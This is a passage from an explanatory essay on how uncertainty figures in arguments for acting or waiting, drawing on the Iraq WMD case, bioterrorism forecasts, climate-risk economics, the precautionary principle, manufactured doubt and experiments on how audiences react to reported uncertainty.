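Officials instead argued that Iraq had to prove it had no weapons. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) traces this shift in the burden of proof through Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003 and the statements of other officials. The demand had some basis, since Iraq had lied about its weapons before and had agreed to disarm. But even an unarmed Iraq would have struggled to prove this, because it had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping full records. Its failure to prove it had no weapons was therefore weak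 evidence that it was armed.

The case for war also combined appeals to uncertainty with claims of certainty. Bush used uncertainty to raise alarm when he warned against waiting for "the smoking gun that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Yet Rumsfeld had said at the June press conference that Iraq had a biological weapons programme "without question". If the agencies could miss major events for thirteen years, they needed strong positive evidence to be that sure, and they did not have it. After the invasion in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s.

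Stern and Wiener point out that Bush was using the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious harm. His administration rejected the principle when Europeans applied it to hormones in beef or to the climate. Many of his opponents supported precaution on those issues but not as a reason for war. Stern and Wiener argue that both sides should compare all the risks of acting with those of waiting. A needless ban on a food additive and a needless war are both false positives, but the war kills people, so a government should demand much stronger evidence before starting one.

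### Leitenberg's charge of exaggeration

In January 2005, the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, called biological weapons the greatest existential threat in the world and said an attack within ten years was "inevitable". Tara O'Toole, who helped design Dark Winter, called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Asked whether she was right, Leitenberg answered "No. Absolutely not", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006).

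Leitenberg documented several habits that made the danger look greater than it was. People counted hoaxes as biological incidents. They used the word "bioterrorism" for everything, which made it easy to credit small groups with the abilities of a superpower. They also quoted the worst casualty estimates, although the results of a large release varied by a factor of about 100,000 in the models he cited. Frist told an audience at Harvard Medical School that the Soviet Union had stockpiled 25 times as much engineered anthrax every year as the highest published estimate of its whole stock. Leitenberg traced the error to a figure for what Soviet factories could have made in wartime.

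Leitenberg's best evidence concerned al-Qaeda, whose members had spent several years on biological weapons in Afghanistan. When American forces arrived in late 2001, the group apparently had no disease agent and had not begun laboratory work. Leitenberg also thought that the warnings were counterproductive because they interested terrorists in these weapons. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, supports him. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

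By 2005 Congress had approved almost $30 billion for biodefence in four years. Leitenberg contrasted the $1.76 billion that the National Institutes of Health was to spend on biodefence research in the 2006 budget year with $120 million for influenza, which killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year. Average deaths can understate the risk of a rare disaster, which kills nobody in most years. But influenza also causes rare disasters, including three pandemics in the twentieth century, so warnings of another pandemic had a precedent that warnings of a terrorist epidemic lacked.

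### Skill as a barrier

Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) later offered a deeper explanation for the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda. Both emphasised tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a task and cannot fully write down. Vogel studied experiments that commentators had cited as proof that anyone could now make a dangerous virus, and found that the scientists had relied on practical experience that their published methods did not convey.

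Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared state weapons programmes with Aum's. Even governments with ample money and trained scientists made slow progress when they managed their teams badly. Secrecy slowed progress further because it stopped specialists from learning from one another, and a terrorist group needs more secrecy than a state does.

This argument is stronger than pointing to the lack of attacks, because it gives a reason to expect failure and can be tested. If beginners regularly succeeded at comparable harmless laboratory work with only written help, perhaps from an AI model, the barrier would be lower than Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought. Their argument offers little reassurance about insiders, who already have the skill. Biodefence spending increased the number of people with the relevant training, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, someone with that training had carried out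 the anthrax attack.

### What a quiet record can show

People who took the threat more seriously replied that rare catastrophes leave few past cases to judge by. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack were 1% a year, there would still be a 37% chance of a century without one. Even if it were 3% a year, which comes to 14% over five years, there would be about a 5% chance of a century without an attack.

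Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity specialist, told Congress in February 2005 that the past was a poor guide. He argued that defences take years to build, and that in that time the spread of knowledge and equipment would "inevitably" bring biological weapons within reach of people who wanted to use them. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is a longer time than "several" years. Epstein had a good argument for starting early on defences that take a long time, such as vaccines, but without a date or a rate it was no basis for deciding how much to spend.

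Preparation may also have deterred attackers, since a terrorist has less reason to spread a disease that doctors can quickly contain. This is the prevention problem again, but the dates partly resolve it. Aum made its attempts in the early 1990s, and al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan ended in December 2001. Nearly all of the $30 billion came later, so it cannot explain why either group failed, though it could help explain why nobody has succeeded since.

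### The World at Risk forecast

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by Congress, warned in *World at Risk* that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. *The Clock Is Ticking*, a later progress report by the commission, repeats the sentence. The commission also judged in 2008 that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear, an assessment it restated in its 2010 letter and report to President Barack Obama.

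According to Government Technology, the chairman, former senator Bob Graham, said the conclusion followed six months of work and more than 250 interviews. But the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* argued that the commission never explained how it got from the interviews to "more likely than not". The commission called its assessment unanimous, yet the Arms Control Association reports that one member, Henry Sokolski, criticised the prediction when it appeared.

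Terrorists had carried out no nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack by the end of 2013. Someone could still say that the forecast came true, because American criminal law counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction and prosecutors used that charge after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. But the commission was plainly worried about nuclear and biological weapons. Defenders could also point to the word "unless" and say that the world acted in time, although in January 2010 the commission itself gave the US government a failing grade for its readiness to respond to a biological attack.

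An even chance over five years is about 13% a year, because 0.87 multiplied by itself five times is 0.5. To see how much the quiet years should count against the forecast, compare it with a rival view that the chance over five years was 5%. Suppose an observer in 2008 thought the two views equally likely to be right. Five quiet years had a probability of 50% on the commission's view and 95% on the rival view. By Bayes' rule, the commission's view then has a probability of:

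(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725, or about 34%

So the quiet years weakened the commission's view without refuting it. More quiet years weaken it further, if the yearly risk on each view stays the same. Effective precautions would slow the process:

| Quiet years | Probability of the commission's view, if precautions did nothing | If precautions halved the yearly risk on both views |
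|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 42% |
| 10 | 22% | 34% |
| 15 | 13% | 28% |

The fifteen-year count runs to the end of 2023. It covers nuclear and biological attacks but excludes chemical ones, because Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria from the mid-2010s.

The observer's forecast falls more slowly than the observer's confidence in the commission. In 2008, averaging the two views gave a 27.5% chance of an attack in the next five years. If precautions had no effect, that figure falls to about 20% after five years without an attack and about 11% after fifteen. These figures cover attacks of any size, so they cannot by themselves justify a precaution that helps only in an epidemic. The observer would also need to know what share of attacks would spread beyond their first victims, and the record contains no case from which to estimate it.

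## Does greater uncertainty argue for waiting or for acting?

Economists have found that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for acting early or the case for waiting. They found this by dropping two simplifications behind the break-even probability, which compares the cost of a precaution with one loss of known size and assumes that someone must decide now. Neither simplification fits the disputes over climate and terrorism well. An epidemic can be small or enormous, the planet could warm by two degrees or five, and a government can often postpone a decision.

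### When damage accelerates

Suppose the damage from warming equals the square of the number of degrees, so that 2°C does 4 units of damage and 4°C does 16. If the planet is certain to warm by 3°C, the damage is 9. If 2°C and 4°C are equally likely, the average warming is still 3°C, but the average damage rises to (4 + 16)/2, or 10, because the extra damage at 4°C outweighs the damage avoided at 2°C.

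If μ is the mean warming and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, then:

expected damage = μ² + σ²

With a mean of 3°C, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the expected damage from 9.25 to 11.25. Other damage curves give different numbers, but a wider spread around the same mean always raises expected damage if each further degree does more harm than the last. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.

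Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, used this result against people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to cut emissions. They simulated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, keeping the mean at 3°C and raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5. Average damage rose from 9.3 to 14.8, and the chance of more than 5°C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%, but the mild outcomes reduced average damage by less than the severe ones increased it. They concluded that "any appeal to uncertainty" about the climate is a reason for more concern about unabated emissions.

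"Any" is too strong, because the result depends on keeping the mean fixed. A sceptic who says climate models exaggerate is arguing for a lower mean. In the example above, lowering the mean from 3°C to about 2.65°C would cancel the effect of tripling the standard deviation. The sceptic needs evidence for the lower figure, which Nic Lewis tried to provide in his reanalysis of climate sensitivity.

The argument also depends on how the precaution reduces warming. If it removes exactly one degree, it prevents 5 units of damage on average, however wide the spread. If it removes a third of the warming, it prevents 5.1 units with the narrow spread and 6.25 with the wide one. Cutting emissions is more like the second case, because each tonne of carbon dioxide causes more warming if the climate is more sensitive.

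Lewandowsky and colleagues extended their argument to disagreement among experts, where it is weaker. Suppose three experts each give a 20% chance of passing some dangerous temperature, or they give 5%, 15% and 40%. The average is 20% either way, so someone who trusts the experts equally and cares about expected cost has equal reason to act in both cases.

Their example of flood defences is more persuasive because it needs no assumption about the cost of damage. If the sea will certainly rise by half a metre, raising a dike by half a metre keeps the risk of flooding the same. If half a metre is only the best estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the dike has to rise by about a metre.

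Uncertainty about interest rates also makes distant harms count for more. Economists discount future benefits, and *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) calculates that $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2% a year but only $2 at 4%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is $8, compared with about $5 at the midpoint rate of 3%.

But the cost of a precaution can also climb faster as the precaution gets stricter. Pindyck noted that the first cuts in pollution may be cheap and the last ones extremely expensive, so uncertainty about how deep the cuts must be also raises their expected cost. He thought a possible tipping point, beyond which damage becomes severe, favoured earlier and stronger action. He then asked how much stronger, and whether countries should return to their 1930 emissions.

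### What a delay can teach

The economists Arrow and Fisher provided the basis for a careful argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the argument with a forest that someone wants to turn into farmland. Nobody can restore the original forest once it is cleared, but an owner who keeps it for now can find out how valuable it is and still clear it later. An analysis that compares only clearing the forest now with keeping it forever leaves out the value of that flexibility.

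Waiting protected the environment in this case because the irreversible step was to destroy something. Waiting can equally favour a polluter when the irreversible step is a regulation. A power company that installs expensive equipment to prevent acid rain cannot get its money back if acid rain turns out to do little harm. Pindyck points out that many environmental decisions involve both kinds of irreversibility, one a reason to delay precautions and the other a reason to take them early. The money spent on a precaution may be unrecoverable, but the loss of a species or a stable climate may also be permanent.

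A small example shows when waiting is better. A precaution has an unrecoverable cost of 10 units. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would eventually do far more than 50 units of harm if nobody acted. If the danger is real, waiting one period causes harm *h*.

| Choice | Cost if the danger is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
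| Wait, learn the truth, and act only if necessary | *h* + 10 | 0 | 2 + 0.2*h* |
| Wait, learn nothing, and then act | *h* + 10 | 10 | 10 + 0.2*h* |

Waiting is the better choice when *h*, the harm done by the delay, is below 40*q*, where *q* is the chance of learning the truth during the delay. If waiting is certain to reveal the truth, *h* must be below 40 units. If the chance is even, *h* must be below 20, and if there is no chance, waiting is never better.

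So an argument for delay needs a reason to expect useful information as well as a claim that information is missing. The OECD chapter also says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Much of the research cigarette companies paid for left *q* close to zero, and people were dying in the meantime. Fred Singer's case for delaying action on climate change at least had the right form, since he claimed that waiting would provide useful information and carry little risk.

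The same reasoning was an argument against rushing to invade Iraq. In early 2003 inspectors were searching the country and would probably have learned a great deal in a few more months, and nobody could undo an invasion.

A reversible precaution is worth taking earlier. Suppose that half the cost is refundable if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and that people will learn whether the danger is real even if no one acts. The expected cost of acting now falls to 10 − 0.8 × 5, or 6, and waiting is better only if *h* is below 20.

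Sometimes, though, people can get the information they need only by acting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) noted that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, regardless of what happened to the land. In 2003, doctors learned that the old smallpox vaccine could inflame the heart, but only after volunteers had received it. Waiting would not have revealed this. In such cases, a small trial may be better than either full action or delay.

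Economists have not found that one kind of irreversibility always matters more. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* states that economic irreversibility is often larger, but revisits that result for cases where damage becomes permanent past a tipping point. The OECD chapter describes a Costa Rican forest study in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than basic questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries.

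The word "irreversible" can also be vague. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Anyone who uses the word to argue for haste or delay should say what would be lost and what it would cost to replace.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the worst outcomes

If damage accelerates fast enough, very unlikely outcomes can make up most of the expected loss. Suppose each possible loss is ten times as large as the one before. How much the larger ones matter then depends on how quickly their probabilities fall:

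| Loss | Probability, falling a hundredfold each time | Added to expected loss | Probability, falling tenfold each time | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1 |

When the probabilities fall a hundredfold with each row, the total approaches 1.11, and an analyst can ignore the largest losses with little error. When they fall only tenfold, every row adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit and any figure the analyst reports depends on where the list stops. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly.

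The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate change resembles the slow case. People learn about ordinary outcomes from experience but learn very little about extremes, so they cannot be confident that the extremes are vanishingly rare. He used 22 studies of climate sensitivity to estimate a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming. After allowing for further feedbacks, such as methane from thawing soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at roughly 5% and above 20°C at roughly 1%.

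Weitzman then proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under common assumptions about how people value consumption, a tail of this kind makes the expected loss infinite, so society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk. He avoided that absurd result by capping how bad a catastrophe could be, but how much society should give up then depends heavily on the cap.

A simplified version of one of his examples shows how heavily. Let welfare be −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and equals 1 today, and let a catastrophe that ends civilisation count as −λ. If its probability is 0.5%, the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is:

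*w* = 1 − 1/(0.995 + 0.005λ)

When λ is 1,000, *w* is 83%, the figure Weitzman gives. It falls to 33% when λ is 100 and to about 4% when λ is 10. Nobody has a good way to choose among these values of λ.

Weitzman concluded that economists who leave out extreme outcomes bear the burden of explaining why those outcomes do not matter. He was much less sure what governments should do. He wondered whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if taken literally, and how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of proposed solutions such as nuclear power. He also listed other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, runaway computer systems and large asteroids, but thought climate change more worrying. Astronomers at least know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

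William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the best-known models of climate policy, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he shows that under this assumption, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion.

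The infinite result also requires a fat enough tail. In Nordhaus's version, it appears only if α, which measures people's aversion to risk, is greater than 1 + *k*, where *k* measures how fast the probability of larger losses falls. He estimated *k* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If *k* is 3, α would have to be above 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because a country in crisis can trade with its neighbours or get help from them, which the world as a whole cannot do.

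Nordhaus also found a mistake in Weitzman's temperature figures, which averaged the upper limits of many studies. This exaggerates the risk if the studies are partly independent, because together they are more precise than any one of them. Steven Sherwood and colleagues later relied on the same fact to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. But Nordhaus's own upper bound, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data, was about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which rules out an infinite loss but not a disaster.

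His most useful suggestion is a way to check whether extremes matter to a particular decision. Suppose a city forbids building within 100 metres of a fault because of the earthquake expected once a century. Planners can repeat the analysis for a once-in-1,000-years earthquake, then for a once-in-10,000-years one. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, they can safely ignore still rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on the rarest events. And if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect the choice.

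Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. He and Nordhaus were closer on those ideas than their dispute suggests. According to The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus also thought uncertainty strengthens the case for action on climate change. The philosopher Dethier argues that they disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

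Extreme outcomes can matter a great deal even when the expected loss is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes that the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5% or less. He adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely in any given year. Quiggin also thought most year 2000 repairs were a waste. The two positions are consistent because an office could fix a failed computer in January 2000, but nobody can quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air.

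### The precautionary principle and its critics

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle. They agreed that governments should not put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage just because they lack "full scientific certainty". This rules out one bad argument for delay but doesn't require anyone to act. Someone still has to show that the threat is serious and the measure cost-effective.

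Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a product or continue an activity. If they cannot show that it is safe, the government should restrict it.

Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that a small chance of complete disaster can justify large expense, but objects that precautions carry risks of their own. A government that had to avoid every possible serious harm could not have vaccinated the public against smallpox, because the vaccine would have killed some people, or withheld the vaccine, because of the risk of an epidemic. In Sunstein's view, a precautionary principle applied to every risk forbids every step, including doing nothing. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only some of the risks.

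This is a strong objection to a universal duty of precaution, but it hardly applies to the Rio version, which is already limited to cost-effective measures. The European Commission adopted a similarly narrow version in 2000. It calls for a scientific assessment of the risk, a proportionate response, a comparison of costs and benefits, and a willingness to revise the measure later. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a different restriction. His version applies when people lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain from taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they take it.

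Each restriction adds premises that make the principle easier to defend. A government that uses the Commission's version comes close to doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), an article in *Regulation* about American defence policy, objects that such analysis relies on information nobody has about how likely and how large the harm is. That is often true, but a rough range of probabilities can be enough if it falls entirely above or below the break-even probability.

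### The same government on both sides

The Bush administration's positions on security and climate are an unusually clear test of whether people apply these principles consistently. In its official security strategy of September 2002, the administration argued that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. A greater threat does lower the break-even probability, but a more expensive response raises it, and war is very expensive. In 2001 President Bush had told senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol partly because of the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions.

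Stern and Wiener compare the Bush administration's language with that of environmental officials. Bush warned in 2002 that waiting for threats to "fully materialize" would mean acting too late. The same year Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a leading Green, made the same demand for evidence about Iraq that industry lobbyists make about environmental rules. He asked at the United Nations whether there were "new and definite findings and facts" to justify an attack.

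People can have good reasons to favour precaution in one case and oppose it in another. The evidence about carbon dioxide was much better than the evidence about Iraqi weapons, and an emissions limit is easier to reverse than an invasion. But these reasons depend on the evidence and consequences in each case. On its own, the claim that waiting for proof is dangerous applies equally to both policies, as does the claim that governments should not act without proof.

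Olivier Godard, whom Stern and Wiener cite, objected that the Iraq war did not follow the more careful versions of the precautionary principle, such as the European Commission's. Stern and Wiener agreed that the war matched only the aggressive versions, and they wanted security policy to be analyzed as carefully. The White House already reviewed the costs and benefits of major environmental and health rules. Stern and Wiener proposed a similar review for counterterrorism, covering the new risks each measure would create as well as the risk it was meant to reduce.

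### What each side has to add

To justify waiting, someone has to name the information that could change the decision and give a reason to expect it by a certain time. They also have to show that the harm done in the meantime will be small compared with the cost that waiting might save. To justify acting now, someone has to show that the precaution would reduce the danger enough to justify its cost and its own risks. If they rely on the worst outcomes, they need some evidence of how likely those outcomes are and how quickly the damage grows.

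Uncertainty alone does not establish any of these premises. A wider range of possible harm can strengthen the arguments for both waiting and acting, because it makes information more valuable and, when damage accelerates, makes inaction more dangerous.

Policymakers can often act on one part of a decision and wait on another. For example, a government can buy smallpox vaccine immediately but vaccinate the public only after an attack.

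## How doubt and alarm persuade: explanations, models and experiments

Appeals to uncertainty often persuade even when the speaker leaves out the premises that would justify the conclusion. Historians and sociologists have tried to explain how companies spread doubt, and political scientists how governments spread alarm, but the two groups seldom use each other's work. Philosophers have modelled how an interested party can mislead people without lying, and psychologists have tested how audiences react to uncertainty.

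### How companies keep a question open

In *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace one method through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. Companies and their allies publicised independent studies that suited them, and they also paid for research and published the results that helped. A few scientists, including Fred Singer, took part in several of these disputes. Oreskes and Conway think these scientists acted less for money than from a belief that regulation threatened free markets.

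In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), the epidemiologist David Michaels, who later ran the US workplace safety agency, described a related practice in which industries that used beryllium or chromium hired consultants to reanalyse unfavourable studies until the danger seemed smaller. Such consultants can find plenty to dispute in research on toxic substances. As a Project Syndicate commentary explains, scientists have to rely on past exposures and animal experiments, and both leave room for doubt.

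Stanford historian Robert Proctor coined the word "agnotology" for the study of how ignorance arises. He distinguishes between questions that nobody has answered yet, questions that researchers chose to pass over, and questions that someone works to keep open. A gap in knowledge can have any of these origins, so its existence does not show that anyone created it.

The sociologist William Freudenburg and two colleagues described a simpler tactic, demanding proof, in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*. Science rarely proves a claim beyond doubt, and most findings about hazards are probabilistic. An industry that persuades an agency to wait for certainty can therefore postpone regulation for decades without disputing any particular finding.

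Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* gives an example from December 2004. On the 21st, a US federal task force said it "could not be sure" that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, and recommended that importing them remain illegal. The next day, the Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and stopped requiring environmental impact statements in its forest plans. The task force used uncertainty to keep a precaution, while the Forest Service used it to drop one. Either agency may have had good reasons for its default, but uncertainty alone did not justify it.

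### How governments inflate a threat

Political scientists use the term threat inflation for what Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". To apply this definition, someone has to say what a disinterested analyst would have concluded. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four more specific signs:

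- Officials make claims outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible.
- They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- They accept alarming evidence more readily than reassuring evidence.
- They argue in a circle, for example by citing a leader's hostility as evidence that he has weapons and the weapons as evidence that he is hostile.

Realist scholars, who emphasise that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, doubt that exaggerated threats need much explanation. According to Thrall and Cramer, realists think that leaders who cannot rule out a danger reasonably plan for the worst, and that critics usually recognise the exaggeration only in hindsight. Other scholars attribute it to mental shortcuts, national identity or the political rewards of frightening voters.

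The realist explanation accounts well for officials who assume the worst on every question, since a cautious leader would do the same, but it does not explain why such a leader would hide the uncertainty. Shortly before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, the Bush administration released part of an intelligence assessment but, Kaufmann reports, kept forty caveats and dissents secret. It declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

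Secrecy gave the administration an advantage that cigarette companies never had. Anyone could read Doll and Hill's studies, but only people with a security clearance could read the unpublished part of the assessment. Analysts who had read it could leak it, but they risked retaliation, and far more leaks came after the invasion than before. Officials also benefit when the public assumes they know more than they can reveal. When pollsters asked Americans in December 2002 whom they would believe about Iraq, 52% chose the administration and 36% chose the international inspectors, even though the inspectors were searching the country.

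According to a chapter from the Cato Institute, which generally favours a smaller American military role abroad, a few agencies and contractors gain a great deal from defending against a threat, while each taxpayer bears so little of the cost that hardly anyone organises to argue that the danger is small. The same logic fits manufactured doubt, because a regulation can cost a few companies a great deal of money, while the people it would save from cancer do not know who they are.

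Both groups of scholars mostly study cases in which the persuasion worked. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, points out that some attempts to stoke fear fail. For example, few health workers volunteered for the smallpox vaccination campaign, even though it began little more than a year after the anthrax letters.

### Misleading people with true results

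It is hard to tell from history how much the tobacco companies' use of science delayed regulation, because they also donated to politicians and many legislators smoked. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to see whether the method could work without these other influences.

In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that succeeds half the time with a new one that is slightly better and succeeds, say, 55% of the time. They know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each round has four steps:

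1. Scientists who think the new treatment is probably better try it on a fixed number of cases and share the results with some of their colleagues.
2. Policy makers, who do no research, hear results directly from some of the scientists.
3. A propagandist looks at everyone's results and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one.
4. The scientists and policy makers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

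All the results are genuine, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists. Yet in many runs the policy makers became nearly certain of a false conclusion, even as the scientists became nearly certain of the truth.

A propagandist depends on studies that reach the wrong conclusion by chance. A treatment that succeeds 55% of the time will succeed in fewer than half the cases about 26% of the time in a study of 10 cases, and about 13% of the time in a study of 100. If scientists divide 1,000 cases into 100 studies of 10 cases each, they will produce about 26 misleading papers. If they divide them into 10 studies of 100 cases each, they will produce about one.

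How much harm these papers do depends on what else the policy maker hears. If the only possible success rates are 55% and 45%, each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides the odds by the same amount. So the policy maker's belief depends only on the surplus of successes over failures, which is about 100 over 1,000 cases (550 − 450). Suppose a policy maker starts out 25% confident in the new treatment, hears half of the studies from scientists, and then receives all the misleading ones from the propagandist:

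| How scientists divide 1,000 cases | Surplus in studies heard from scientists | Surplus in the propagandist's papers | Total | Final confidence in the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 | +50 | −79 | −29 | 0.1% |
| 10 studies of 100 | +50 | −8 | +42 | over 99.9% |

When the studies are small, the policy maker ends up almost certain of something false, even though reading all hundred studies once would leave someone almost certain of the truth.

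Part of the effect arises because the policy maker hears some misleading papers twice and counts them both times. Weatherall and colleagues consider this realistic, but they also ran the model without it and found that the propagandist had less influence. In the example above, counting each paper once raises the total from −29 to about +10, and the policy maker's confidence rises to a little over 70%. The propagandist would then succeed only with people who hear fewer than about 44% of the studies from scientists.

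More research can help the propagandist. If policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also help a propagandist who is already winning, because it gives them more time to mislead everyone else. In other models, though, scientists are more likely to reach the truth if they do not agree too quickly.

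A propagandist who funds research to cast doubt on a new treatment does best with the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 studies of one case each, the propagandist can publish about 450 failures and withhold the 550 successes. A single study of 1,000 cases would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist with no useful result to publish.

Journalists can mislead people in a similar way without meaning to. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers took longer to accept the better treatment. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to balance their coverage of controversial subjects, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its science on the air.

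Real people could be harder to fool than the model's policy makers, who treat the propagandist's papers as a fair sample. Someone who knew how the propagandist chose the papers would ask how many other studies there were. The model also cannot show how many people the cigarette companies misled.

The arithmetic works equally well for raising alarm. If a product is harmless, an activist can collect the studies that, by chance, link it to disease. The Bush administration similarly published the alarming findings of the 2002 intelligence assessment and withheld the dissents.

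### What audiences make of uncertainty

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people and found that how much trust falls depends on how the uncertainty is expressed.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for people who saw only the estimate, 4.31 for those who saw the range and 3.51 for those who read the sentence.

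Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, they found these effects:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number (*d*) | Effect on trust in the source (*d*) |
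|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a wide range, 10% to 34%, slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

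Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the range around a number made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Without context, readers seem to notice that a figure is uncertain but not how uncertain it is, which helps anyone who wants to pass off a small uncertainty as a large one. However, in these experiments the sources admitted their own uncertainty, and people may react differently when an opponent points it out.

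Reporting that experts disagree may do more harm than reporting an error range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments. Most of the harmful effects came from texts that showed scientists in conflict, while error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combines 43 articles and shows less of a contrast. Disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12), but so did technical uncertainty (−0.15), and neither affected how credible people found the information.

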